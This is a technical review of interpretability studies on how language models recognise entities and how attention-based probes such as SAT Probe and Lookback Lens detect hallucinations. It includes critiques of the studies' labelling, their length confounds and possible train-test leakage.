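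In Gemma 2 2B, two such heads stood out across entity types, one in layer 18 and one in layer 20. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the layer-18 head promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", and the layer-20 head promotes "NBA" and "basketball". For the song "Boombastic", both promote "reggae" and "Jamaican". Ferrando and colleagues call these attribute-extraction heads. They resemble the "subject heads" described by Chughtai and colleagues. In a subject head, attention to the name contributes at least ten times as much to the head's direct effect on the answer as attention to the relation words.

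Both heads attended more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. This correlation alone does not show that knowing a name causes the stronger attention, because known and unknown names also differ in length, spelling and many other ways.

### Adding the direction to a name

To test for a causal effect, Ferrando and colleagues changed the hidden state at the last token of the name and left the prompt alone:

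new hidden state = x + αu

Here u is the direction of the chosen latent and α is the strength of the push. Researchers call this steering. They suspected that it would act through the name's key. If W_K is the matrix that produces keys, and we ignore the normalisation that models apply first, the name's score changes by a simple amount:

new score = old score + α × q · (u W_K) / √d

If the query q and the transformed direction u W_K point in opposing directions, the score falls. The softmax can turn a moderate fall in the score into a large fall in the weight. In the invented example from the first section, "James" had a score of 3 and an attention weight of 0.76. If steering lowered that score to 1 and didn't change the scores of the other three tokens, the weight would fall to 0.30.

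Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced attention to the name even when the model knew the entity, and adding the known-entity direction to unknown names increased it. Attention changed more in the attribute-extraction heads than in other heads. Ferrando and colleagues show the size of these changes only in charts, but they also compared each direction with ten randomly chosen latents, steering at the same layer and strength on 100 prompts. For each random latent, they tested whether the entity direction had a larger effect on average attention. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons were statistically significant.

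| Model | Known-entity direction raised attention more | Unknown-entity direction lowered attention more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, unlike in the other two models, the best unknown-entity direction barely lowered attention. The second-best direction lowered it more than nine of the ten random latents did, which suggests that the 9B model has a similar mechanism, but testing a second direction after the first failed makes a positive result more likely by chance. It's hard to know from three models of 2 to 9 billion parameters whether the effect weakens with size.

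The pushes were also fairly large, with a strength α of 100 in the Gemma models and 20 in Llama. In a related experiment on refusals, Ferrando and colleagues used strengths of 400 to 550 in Gemma, which they describe as about twice the length of the hidden state. A strength of 100 is therefore between a third and a half of the hidden state's length. The experiments show that the direction can change attention, but not how much of the natural difference in attention between known and unknown names it accounts for.

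They also don't isolate the effect of the keys. By layer 18, earlier heads may have carried some of the altered hidden state to the last token and changed its query as well. Intervening on the keys alone would separate the two effects.

### Recognition comes before retrieval

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the separation scores rise until about layer 9 and then level off. The two attribute-extraction heads are in layers 18 and 20, so the model has usually separated known names from unknown ones well before these heads act. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports a compatible order for the facts themselves, in that replacing the hidden state at the name could change the answer at an earlier layer than replacing it at the final token.

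A name's hidden state can't depend on later words, so the familiarity signal at "James" is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about his sport or his birthplace. To the extent that this signal sets the attention weight, a detector like SAT Probe measures how familiar the name is to the model in general.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that patterns in the questions often inflate error detectors' scores, and that the model's awareness of its own knowledge contributes much less than earlier work suggested. A detector that learns to associate obscure names with errors would be useful in practice, but it might not distinguish an easy question from a hard one about the same person.

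Attention to a name reflects more than familiarity, because the score also depends on the last token's query, which can include information about the relation. Chughtai and colleagues found that how strongly a subject head attends to the name sometimes depends on the relation. The attention weight could therefore carry some information about the particular fact, but the steering experiments don't measure how much.

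### Later evidence for familiarity signals

Later studies mostly agree that models represent whether a name is familiar, but they disagree about how concentrated that representation is. Their interventions measure effects on refusals or answers instead of attention.

A 2025 study by Anthropic in the Transformer Circuits Thread found a similar mechanism in the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for known entities suppress them. When the researchers activated the known-answer features in a question about an invented person, Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. However, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse a question about Michael Jordan. The study supports the claim that models recognise names, but its method doesn't trace what causes an attention pattern,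 so it doesn't test whether recognition changes attention.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) is the largest comparison across models, covering 12 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. It used the names of 1,200 real Polish people and cities, along with 240 invented names. In the largest model of each of the four families, a probe on the hidden state at the end of the question separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. The best classifier that used only spelling reached 0.79, so spelling accounts for a good part of the signal but probably not all of it.

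Brzezinka also steered Gemma 4 12B along a familiarity direction. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for 42 well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model made up fluent biographies instead. Random directions of equal length never produced a refusal, but at the strengths where familiarity steering had its full effect, they reduced all the output to gibberish. This makes them a weak control, because a model that writes only gibberish can't refuse.

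Of the four largest models, only Gemma refused any questions. The other three gave 1,600 answers each and never refused, although their hidden states also separated real names from invented ones. A model can evidently have a signal for whether a name is familiar without using it to refuse questions.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gives a reason not to treat refusals as more evidence about recall. In Qwen3-1.7B, pushing the hidden state along a refusal direction turned most wrong answers into the opening words of a refusal, but only about a third continued as real refusals. Forcing the opening words without changing the hidden state produced real refusals at the same rate. The opposite push turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the reply begins and not the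 knowledge behind it. A familiarity direction could work on refusals in the same way, without affecting the retrieval of facts. Ferrando and colleagues' results from Llama also suggest that refusals and retrieval can change independently, since the known-entity direction raised attention but did not reduce refusals.

The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports evidence against a compact familiarity mechanism. It used transcoders, a tool related to sparse autoencoders, and identified 106 features that were active for three known people and for none of the unknown names. Removing all 106 lowered the probability of "basketball" for Michael Jordan by 1.8 points, while removing 535 random features lowered it by 7.0 points on average. The post concludes that recognition is spread across thousands of features. But the random set was five times as large, and the shared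 features lowered the probability slightly more per feature, so the comparison is weak evidence against Ferrando and colleagues.

### Weak attention to names the model knows

Training a model on questions about unfamiliar people can also weaken its attention to names it already knows. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts about fictional people, such as their birth year and university. It then trained the model to answer questions, some of them about people it had never encountered. When all the training questions about one kind of fact concerned new people, accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than half for people the model had already learned about. Attention to their names fell along with accuracy.

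Here, the model had learned about the people in the test and hadn't been taught anything different about them, but the way it responded to questions of that kind had changed. A detector would measure the same weak attention as for an unknown name, but the remedy might differ. An unknown name requires outside information, whereas here more training on familiar facts helped.

### A known name with an unknown fact

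Familiarity also can't explain why a model gets one fact about a person right and another wrong. Ferrando and colleagues tested up to six attributes of a film, so a film could count as known even if the model got four wrong. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) criticise this definition of knowledge in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*. In their data, Gemma 2 2B knew some facts but not others about just over half of the entities (1,865 of 3,669).

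For such an entity, the known-entity direction could raise attention to the name even when the model lacks the fact in question. The head would then attend strongly to the name but extract nothing relevant from it. Chughtai and colleagues give a harmless example, a head that extracts sports from people's names but none from "Stephen Hawking". The same process can produce an error, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named a famous one that he didn't write. The Transformer Circuits Thread study found that some of the known-entity features were active in that case.

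Hidden states do seem to contain information about individual facts. Tamoyan and colleagues trained probes to predict whether Gemma 2 would recall a particular attribute, and reached an AUROC of about 0.90. They counted a fact as known if most of the relevant answer tokens were among the model's top 500 guesses, and as forgotten if most were in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary. This excluded many uncertain cases, which made the task easier. Ferrando and colleagues found a weaker signal in a more realistic test. In an older Gemma chat model, a single latent measured just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The latent was also active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

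It is unclear whether a model also attends less to a name it knows when it lacks the particular fact being asked for. Ferrando and colleagues compared attention to known and unknown names, but they did not compare attention to the same name across facts the model knows and facts it doesn't.

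## Which wrong answers come with strong attention?

A model can attend strongly to a name and still state something false about it, for example when it gives an answer it merely associates with that name. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that such errors look much like correct answers inside the model. In Llama 3 8B, a detector using attention weights on the name separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.92 for other errors.

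Cheang and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model may therefore complete both "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". They treat the first completion as correct and the second as an error that draws on the same association. The first is also false, since Obama taught law in Chicago but studied elsewhere. Their point that the same association can produce both true and false answers still holds, though "worked in" would have made a better example.

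### Sorting errors by what they depend on

Cheang and colleagues divide wrong answers into two groups. In an associated hallucination, the model relies on a strong learned link between the subject of the question and the answer, such as the link between Obama and Chicago. In an unassociated hallucination, the answer depends little on the subject. For example, a model that knows nothing about someone called Brenda Johnston may give her birthplace as Portland.

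Neither definition requires the model to have learned the right answer, so an associated hallucination can also come from a model that never learned it. *HACK* (2025) studies a narrower category, in which a model has learned the right answer but gives a wrong one with high certainty.

The experiment used 12,293 prompts that asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or birth date, so the data don't include the Obama example. Cheang and colleagues left out citizenship because a model can often guess it from the name, the same kind of shortcut that may have inflated SAT Probe's score on mother tongue.

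Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B answered every prompt, and a program and a second language model checked the answers against Wikidata. Cheang and colleagues then blocked attention to the subject's tokens and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token shifted. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

Here P is the distribution before blocking, Q is the distribution after it, and KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / M(y)), summed over the possible next tokens y. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. Suppose blocking cuts the probability of the model's answer from 0.9 to 0.1. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, the divergence is 0.53. If blocking only cuts the probability from 0.3 to 0.2, the divergence is 0.01.

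A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about one error in six was associated. Mistral's split was similar, at 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655.

Associated errors were more common for well-known people. Cheang and colleagues split the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. For Llama 3 8B, the results in the lowest and highest groups were:

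| Subject's popularity | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Cheang and colleagues point out that if people mostly ask about popular subjects, associated errors could be a substantial share of the errors they see. But even in the most popular group, unassociated errors were more than twice as common as associated ones.

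### The same pattern inside the model

Cheang and colleagues also measured the length of the attention contribution from the subject to the last token, much as Yuksekgonul and colleagues had done for basketball players. In the middle layers, this contribution was large for correct answers and associated errors, and smaller for unassociated errors.

The hidden states at the last token followed the same pattern. Cheang and colleagues compared these states between prompts in each group using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was about 0.9 for all three groups in the early layers. By layer 25 of 32, it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. Their explanation is that information about the particular person pushes the hidden states apart, so when little of it reaches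 the last token, the prompts' shared wording dominates and the states stay closer together.

As a result, unassociated errors formed their own cluster, while associated errors were mixed in with correct answers. The silhouette coefficient, which is near 0 for overlapping groups and 1 for perfectly separated ones, was 0.397 for unassociated errors and 0.002 for associated errors, each measured against correct answers.

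### Five detectors, two kinds of error

To see what this means for error detection, Cheang and colleagues tested three trained probes and two simple scores. They trained each probe on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, tested it on 200 of each, and repeated this with five random splits. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3 8B:

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
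| Hidden state at the end of the name, from three layers | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention weights from the last prompt token to the name, from all layers | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token, from the final layer | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Only the second detector uses attention, following the approach of SAT Probe. With Mistral, it scored 0.58 on associated errors and 0.87 on unassociated ones. A score based on agreement among five sampled answers had the same problem with Llama, reaching 0.62 on associated errors and 0.84 on unassociated ones.

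An overall AUROC can hide this weakness. Suppose a detector scored 0.58 on associated errors and 0.92 on unassociated ones. With Llama's mix of errors, its overall AUROC would be about 0.87, even though it would barely beat guessing on associated errors, which make up one error in six. Page views alone give an AUROC of 0.87 on unassociated errors, so much of the attention detector's success on those errors may come from recognising obscure people.

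Even the best of the five detectors, the last-token probe, would be hard to use on associated errors. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 60% of them but also flagged 32% of correct answers. At those rates, it would raise about 845 correct alarms and 1,125 false ones across all of Llama's correct answers and associated errors.

Training the model to refuse ran into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 refusals that replaced wrong answers. When the wrong answers were unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new prompts of that kind, compared with only 33% when they were associated errors.

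The first of these models was no more likely to refuse prompts that had led to associated errors (28%) than prompts it had originally answered correctly (29.5%).

### How much of the result follows from the labels?

Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal signals mainly reflect whether a model is recalling learned information, not whether its answer is true. One objection is that they sorted the errors by blocking attention, so associated errors are by definition those in which attention to the subject matters a lot. Strong attention to the subject is therefore unsurprising in these errors.

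The threshold makes this worse because every associated error has an above-average shift, while many correct answers have small ones. A rule that treats weak attention as a warning is therefore likely to miss associated errors and catch unassociated ones. Almost any detector would look poor on errors chosen because they lack the sign it relies on.

A trained probe could use the same imbalance in reverse, by learning that wrong answers in this test tend to depend more on the subject. The scores of 0.58 to 0.69 may therefore overstate how well the probes detect false answers, which would favour Cheang and colleagues' conclusion. A fairer test would compare right and wrong answers with equally large shifts.

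Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the attention result is expected given their labelling. As independent evidence, they corrupted the hidden states of the subject and of the last token. Both corruptions strongly affected correct answers and associated errors, but affected unassociated errors less.

This only partly answers the objection. Information in the subject's hidden states can reach the last token only through attention, so corrupting those states tests much the same dependence as blocking attention does. The last token's hidden state also depends on attention, because by the later layers it contains information that attention has moved there.

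The probes on hidden states are better evidence. Cheang and colleagues trained them on answers labeled right or wrong, so the probes could have used any sign of falsehood, related to attention or not, yet they detected little. But the last-token probe used only the final layer, and a different layer or more training data might have revealed more. The experiment shows that several common detectors mostly track recall, but it doesn't rule out that the hidden states contain information about truth.

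Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, provide a test that avoids the labelling problem. They trained small models on profiles of invented people whose surnames were linked to attributes such as birth city. The surname determined the attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. They could therefore strengthen the association by raising ρ, without sorting errors by attention.

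Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but most of them failed at ρ = 0.9, including linear probes on the hidden states. One detector used attention maps, but it summarized each head's whole map and didn't measure attention to the surname. The experiment therefore supports the general claim about associations more directly than the claim about attention to a name.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They grouped the questions by how often the entities in the question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. Detection worsened as this overlap grew, and in the group with the most overlap, most detectors did barely better than guessing. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, which they could test only through their outputs, reported confidence was higher when the overlap was high.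 These results make it less likely that the problem is limited to models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### When a common condition overrides a rare one

Strong associations can also cause errors in questions with two conditions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked OLMo 7B, a model with public training data, for outstanding female AI scientists. Its answer included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are both men. They call this knowledge overshadowing. Condition A overshadows condition B if the model answers as though B were absent:

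p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A)

In this example, A is "AI scientists" and B is "female". The answer meets the first condition and ignores the second.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether unbalanced training data causes this by fine-tuning models on made-up facts in which one condition was 10 to 100 times as common as another. They measured how often a model gave the common condition's answer to questions about the rare condition, then divided that by how often it correctly gave the same answer to questions about the common condition. For example, a model that gave this answer to 45% of the questions about the rare condition and 90% of those about the common one would have a relative hallucination rate of 50%.

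For questions about where an event happened, Llama-2 7B's rate rose from 51.2% at a ratio of 10 to 1 to 74.4% at 100 to 1. For questions containing "not", it rose from 72.7% to 83.0%. The models had seen the rare condition in training, so these errors don't simply come from missing information.

A follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, fitted the relation with a logarithm:

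R = α log(P / P_c)

Here R is the relative hallucination rate, P is the ratio of common to rare examples, and α and P_c are fitted constants. Each tenfold increase in P adds the same amount to R. The rate also rose with the logarithm of model size, and with the logarithm of the prompt's length relative to the overlooked words. For example, when asked about a dead cat put in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o gave a 0% chance of finding it alive, but it answered 50% when a longer description of the box surrounded the word "dead".

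During overshadowing, a model may attend only weakly to some of the conditions in a prompt. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained small Pythia models on random tokens and followed the attention heads that mattered most for telling a common prompt from a rare one. While overshadowing lasted, these heads attended little to the token that distinguished the two prompts. As the model learned to answer the rare prompt correctly, heads with strong attention to that token appeared.

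This differs from the Obama case, in which the question has one subject and the model attends to it strongly. In an overshadowing error, the model may attend strongly to "AI scientists" and weakly to "female". A detector that measures attention only to the most prominent condition would miss the error, but one that scores each condition separately, as SAT Probe does, might catch it. But the evidence for this comes from very simple prompts, and attention changed during training, when much else in the model was changing too.

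The effect of model size is also less clear than the fitted law suggests. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, larger models began overshadowing earlier but recovered faster, and overshadowing often rose to nearly 100% before falling to zero. The result of comparing model sizes could therefore depend on when training stops.

Recent commercial models still make errors that look like overshadowing. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,925 questions that each describe a scientist in terms that fit two people, then add a fact that rules one of them out. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. The models made many of these errors even when they answered questions about the separate facts correctly. The study didn't examine attention weights, so the results don't show whether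 the models attended weakly to the decisive fact or attended to it and failed to use it.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of question in *When the Wrong Key Wins* to measure how much an answer depends on particular words. One example asks whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but had no association with an act called the All-Stars. The second condition rules out Clapton, but the model chose him anyway, perhaps because it associates the record label more strongly with him than with Stewart.

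Tong and colleagues neutralised one keyword at a time by replacing its embedding, the model's initial vector for the word, with an average one. They then measured how far the model's preference between the two candidates moved. The average shift in log-probability per token was 0.453 for wrong answers and 0.500 for correct ones, so strong dependence on a word was not a sign of an error. The two groups differed more in how the keywords interacted. Pairs of keywords pushed towards opposite candidates in 19.3% of cases for wrong answers and 13.7% for correct ones.

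They built a detector that removes the most influential keyword and has the model answer again. If the first answer was wrong, removing a misleading keyword often moves the model towards the correct candidate, whereas removing the keyword after a right answer tends to leave the model undecided. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions for which the model knew the relevant facts, much higher than Cheang and colleagues' probes scored on associated errors, though the questions were different. The detector requires running the model again, and it finds the most influential keyword by comparing two candidate answers, which an ordinary question doesn't supply.

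## How does the lookback ratio detect answers that ignore a supplied text?

The errors in the previous sections came mostly from the model's stored knowledge, but when a user supplies a document, the right information is already in the prompt. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector for Llama-2 7B Chat that compares attention to the document with attention to the answer so far. On phrases marked in advance, it reached an AUROC of about 0.9, roughly level with classifiers trained on the hidden states. On arbitrary eight-token stretches of text from a new task, its AUROC fell to 0.66, and that of the hidden-state classifiers fell to about 0.58.

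Chuang (2026), in *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models*, gives the example of a summary that says a company's revenue grew when the news article it summarizes reports a 15% fall. Chuang describes this kind of error as a failure of attention, since the model has the correct figure but doesn't use it properly. The detector relies on the weaker assumption that the balance of attention tends to differ between supported and unsupported statements.

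### From attention weights to a score

Suppose that a model has read a context of N tokens, has written t − 1 tokens of its answer and is about to write token t. For each attention head, the method computes two averages and a ratio:

context mean = (total attention weight on the context) / N

new mean = (total attention weight on the answer so far) / (t − 1)

lookback ratio = context mean / (context mean + new mean)

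The ratio is 0.5 when the average context token and the average new token receive the same weight, and it approaches 1 as the context tokens receive more. For example, if a head gives 60% of its attention to a 200-token context and 40% to a 20-token answer, the context mean is 0.6 / 200 = 0.003, the new mean is 0.4 / 20 = 0.02, and the ratio is 0.003 / 0.023, or about 0.13. The ratio is low even though most of the attention goes to the context, because that attention is spread over ten times as many tokens.

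Each new token comes with a list of 1,024 ratios, one for each head in Llama-2 7B. To judge a span of several tokens, Chuang and colleagues average the lists for those tokens into a single list v̄ and apply logistic regression:

P(span is factual) = σ(w · v̄ + b)

The formula has the same form as SAT Probe's, and "factual" here means supported by the context. In an invented example with only two heads, suppose the average ratios are 0.2 and 0.5, the coefficients are 6 and −4, and the constant is 1. The sum is 1.2 − 2.0 + 1 = 0.2, which σ converts to a probability of 0.55. If the first head's ratio rises to 0.4, the probability rises to 0.80. If the second head's ratio rises to 0.7 instead, the probability falls to 0.35. More attention to the source can therefore raise or lower the probability that a statement is factual, depending on the head.

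The ratio treats the whole context as one block. In the revenue example, a head that attended to a paragraph about the company's new headquarters would have the same ratio as one that attended equally strongly to the revenue figure. SAT Probe avoids this by measuring attention to particular words, but those words are hard to identify when a summary could draw on any sentence of an article.

The lookback ratio is also available later than SAT Probe's score, which can be computed before the model answers. The ratio can't be computed until the model has written at least one token, and a span's score is complete only when the model reaches the span's last token. A system could use the ratio to stop or redirect an answer partway through, but not to decide whether to answer.

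The ratios also lag by one token within each span. A model computes its attention weights before it selects the next token, so the weights are the same whichever token it selects. Lookback Lens uses the weights from the step that produces the token. If the first wrong word in a summary is "growth", the ratios for that word reflect the model's state just before it wrote "growth". *AggTruth* (2025), which describes another attention-based detector, concludes that a token's features should come from the following step, when the token can first influence the weights.

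### The ratio moves with length

Dividing by the number of tokens has a side effect. If a head gives a share s of its attention to a context of N tokens and the rest to an answer of M tokens, the formula simplifies to:

lookback ratio = sM / (sM + (1 − s)N)

The ratio depends on M and N as well as on s. In the example above, if the answer grows from 20 tokens to 100 while the head keeps giving 60% of its attention to the document and 40% to the answer, the mean attention per answer token falls from 0.02 to 0.004, and the ratio rises from 0.13 to 0.43. The ratio would therefore more than triple over the course of the answer even for a head that always gives 40% of its attention to the last few words. Doubling the document to 400 tokens, with 20 answer tokens, would lower the ratio from 0.13 to 0.07.

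Not every head keeps fixed shares. *AggTruth* reports that the passage's overall share of attention falls as an answer grows, because the attention spreads over more tokens. For a head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens, the division by length corrects for this exactly:

| Tokens in the answer | Ratio with fixed shares (60% to the document) | Ratio with even attention |
|---|---|---|
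| 20 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The ratio therefore changes with length by different amounts in different heads, and a classifier that uses the ratios from 1,024 heads can probably estimate how far into an answer a span is.

That matters because errors often aren't spread evenly through answers. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had several models write long summaries of Wikipedia articles and divided each summary into five equal parts. They broke the sentences into separate facts and scored how well the article supported each one. With articles of about 8,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's average score fell from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last. As the summaries grew, attention also shifted towards the text already written. Mistral 7B was the exception, showing no consistent decline in support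 and no similar shift in attention.

Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that attention to generated text contributes to hallucination. It also means that a detector's low score could reflect a statement's position as much as the way the model used its source. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tended to be longer and that simple length statistics often matched more sophisticated hallucination detectors. Chuang and colleagues don't compare Lookback Lens with a classifier that uses only position or length, so we can't tell from their AUROCs how much the lookback ratio adds beyond these.

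### The answers and their labels

Chuang and colleagues trained and tested the detector on two tasks. In the first, Llama-2 7B Chat summarised 1,000 news articles from CNN/DM. In the second, it answered 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, with three documents supplied for each. The document containing the answer was always between two irrelevant ones. Responses could be up to 256 tokens long.

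GPT-4o then compared each response with the source and listed the exact phrases that the source didn't support. It judged 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers to be correct. The labelling cost about $12 for the summaries and $16 for the answers.

Lookback Lens does not use HaluEval, an existing dataset in which GPT-3.5 wrote the false examples and people wrote the true ones, because a classifier trained on it might learn to recognise who wrote the text instead of whether it was accurate. The paper also argues that a model's attention is more meaningful when the model wrote the text itself.

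To check GPT-4o's labels, Chuang and colleagues had three human evaluators review its judgement of each response. A majority agreed with 68 of 70 judgements on summaries and 47 of 50 on answers. The summaries came from XSum, a different news collection from the one used for training. The evaluators could see GPT-4o's judgement before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree. They judged only whether GPT-4o's verdict was right, not whether it had marked the correct phrases. The detector learns from those phrases, so its training labels may be less reliable than the 97% agreement on summaries suggests.

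### Comparison with the hidden states

Chuang and colleagues tested two ways of dividing up a response. With marked spans, the unsupported examples are the phrases that GPT-4o listed. The supported examples are the text before the first such phrase, the text after the last one, and whole responses without errors. With sliding windows, the detector scores every run of eight consecutive tokens, and a window counts as hallucinated if it contains any part of a listed phrase. Sliding windows are closer to real use, where nobody marks the suspicious phrases in advance.

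The main baselines were classifiers that used Llama's hidden states at layer 24, 28 or 32, averaged over the same spans. Each detector was tested on the task it was trained on and then on the other task. The same-task tests used two-fold validation, which splits the data in half and uses each half once for training and once for testing. The table gives the AUROCs for Lookback Lens and for the layer 28 classifier, which transferred best of the three on marked spans.

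| Detector | Trained on | Spans, same task | Spans, other task | Windows, same task | Windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | Questions | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.661 |
| Hidden state | Questions | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.973 | 0.577 |
| Lookback Lens | Summaries | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.853 | 0.660 |
| Hidden state | Summaries | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.952 | 0.588 |

On marked spans, Lookback Lens and the hidden states performed about equally well. Lookback Lens led by 0.055 when trained and tested on summaries, while the hidden states led by 0.027 when trained on summaries and tested on questions. The other two differences were under 0.02. On windows, the hidden states led by about 0.10 on the training task, and Lookback Lens led by 0.07 to 0.08 on the other task.

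Richer sets of internal features didn't close the gap on transfer. Chuang and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the hidden states of four layers joined into one list of 16,384 numbers, on the average of the hidden states of all 32 layers, and on the outputs of the attention blocks. None scored above 0.61 on windows from the other task.

The Lookback Lens paper also reports results for an entailment model, trained on about 731,000 examples, that uses only the text to predict whether one passage follows from another. It scored 0.571 on windows from summaries and 0.618 on windows from answers, both below Lookback Lens. Such a model may be at a disadvantage here because an eight-token window often isn't a complete statement.

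The large drop between marked spans and windows may have two causes. Chuang and colleagues point out that a window can mix supported and unsupported words, which makes it harder to classify. The marked spans may also have been too easy to classify because of their lengths. An unsupported span may be a single name or number, whereas a supported span can be a whole response of up to 256 tokens. Averages over many tokens vary less than averages over a few, so a classifier could learn to tell long spans from short ones. Windows all have the same length, so a classifier can't use length as a clue, but it could still use position.

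### Did the same answers appear in training and testing?

Chuang and colleagues don't say whether they split the data by window or by response. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so their averaged features are nearly identical. If they split by window, most windows in one half would have near-copies in the other, and a classifier could score well by memorising passages. Splitting by response would prevent this.

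Such leaks have distorted other studies of probes. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), near-duplicate vectors on both sides of the split pushed AUROCs close to 1.0, even in a control that should have shown no signal. Keeping duplicates on the same side removed the leak. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), the near-copies carried opposite labels, so a random split lowered accuracy instead. At one layer, a probe's accuracy was 0.244 with a random split and 0.56 when both copies stayed on the same side.

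Several results for Lookback Lens look as though test data leaked into training. Windows are supposed to be the harder test, yet the hidden-state classifier trained and tested on summaries rose from 0.833 on marked spans to 0.952 on windows. A hidden state has 4,096 entries, four times as many as the list of ratios, so a classifier that reads it has more room to memorise passages. But windows also provide far more training examples than spans do, which could explain the rise without a leak.

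A separate experiment with Llama-2 13B adds to the evidence for the leak. Chuang and colleagues trained a version of Lookback Lens on about 2,500 questions from the training part of Natural Questions and tested it on the usual 2,655, so the task was the same but the training and test questions came from different sets. It scored 0.933 on marked spans, in line with the 7B result, but only 0.637 on windows, compared with 0.871 for the 7B model under two-fold validation. The comparison isn't exact, because the model was different and the training questions came with one document instead of three, but neither difference visibly lowered the score on marked spans.

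If the halves did overlap, both detectors' scores on windows from the training task are too high, and the hidden-state detector may lead by 0.10 mostly because it memorized passages better. The scores on the other task avoid this problem because summaries and answers come from different datasets, so they are the best guide to performance on new text. Lookback Lens scores higher there, though an AUROC of 0.66 would still mean many false alarms.

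### Why some heads signal truth when they look at the answer

The useful heads are spread through the model. Chuang and colleagues retrained the detector on smaller sets of heads and tested each version on marked spans from the task it was not trained on. With the ten heads that had the largest coefficients, positive or negative, the AUROC was 0.712 for the detector trained on questions and 0.792 for the one trained on summaries. With 100 heads, the scores were 0.828 and 0.811, close to the 0.853 and 0.820 for all 1,024.

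The middle layers were the most informative. Layers 13 to 16 alone scored 0.812 and 0.782, and layers 17 to 20 were almost as good, while the first four layers scored 0.696 and 0.640. No group of four layers matched the full set.

Some heads have positive coefficients, so a high lookback ratio counts as a sign that the statement is supported, as expected if hallucinations come from neglecting the source. Other heads have negative coefficients, so attending to the answer counts as a sign of support. The detector needs both kinds of head. It scored 0.754 and 0.744 with only the 100 most positive heads, and 0.744 and 0.730 with only the 100 most negative.

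Chuang and colleagues suggest that the positive heads tie the answer to the source and the negative heads keep it consistent with itself. In an invented example, a model summarizing an article might mention two sisters and then write that "the younger" won a prize. To get the next detail right, the model has to find the prize in the article and keep track of which sister it has just named. A head that tracks the sister should attend to the answer, and if that attention is weak, the model could confuse the two.

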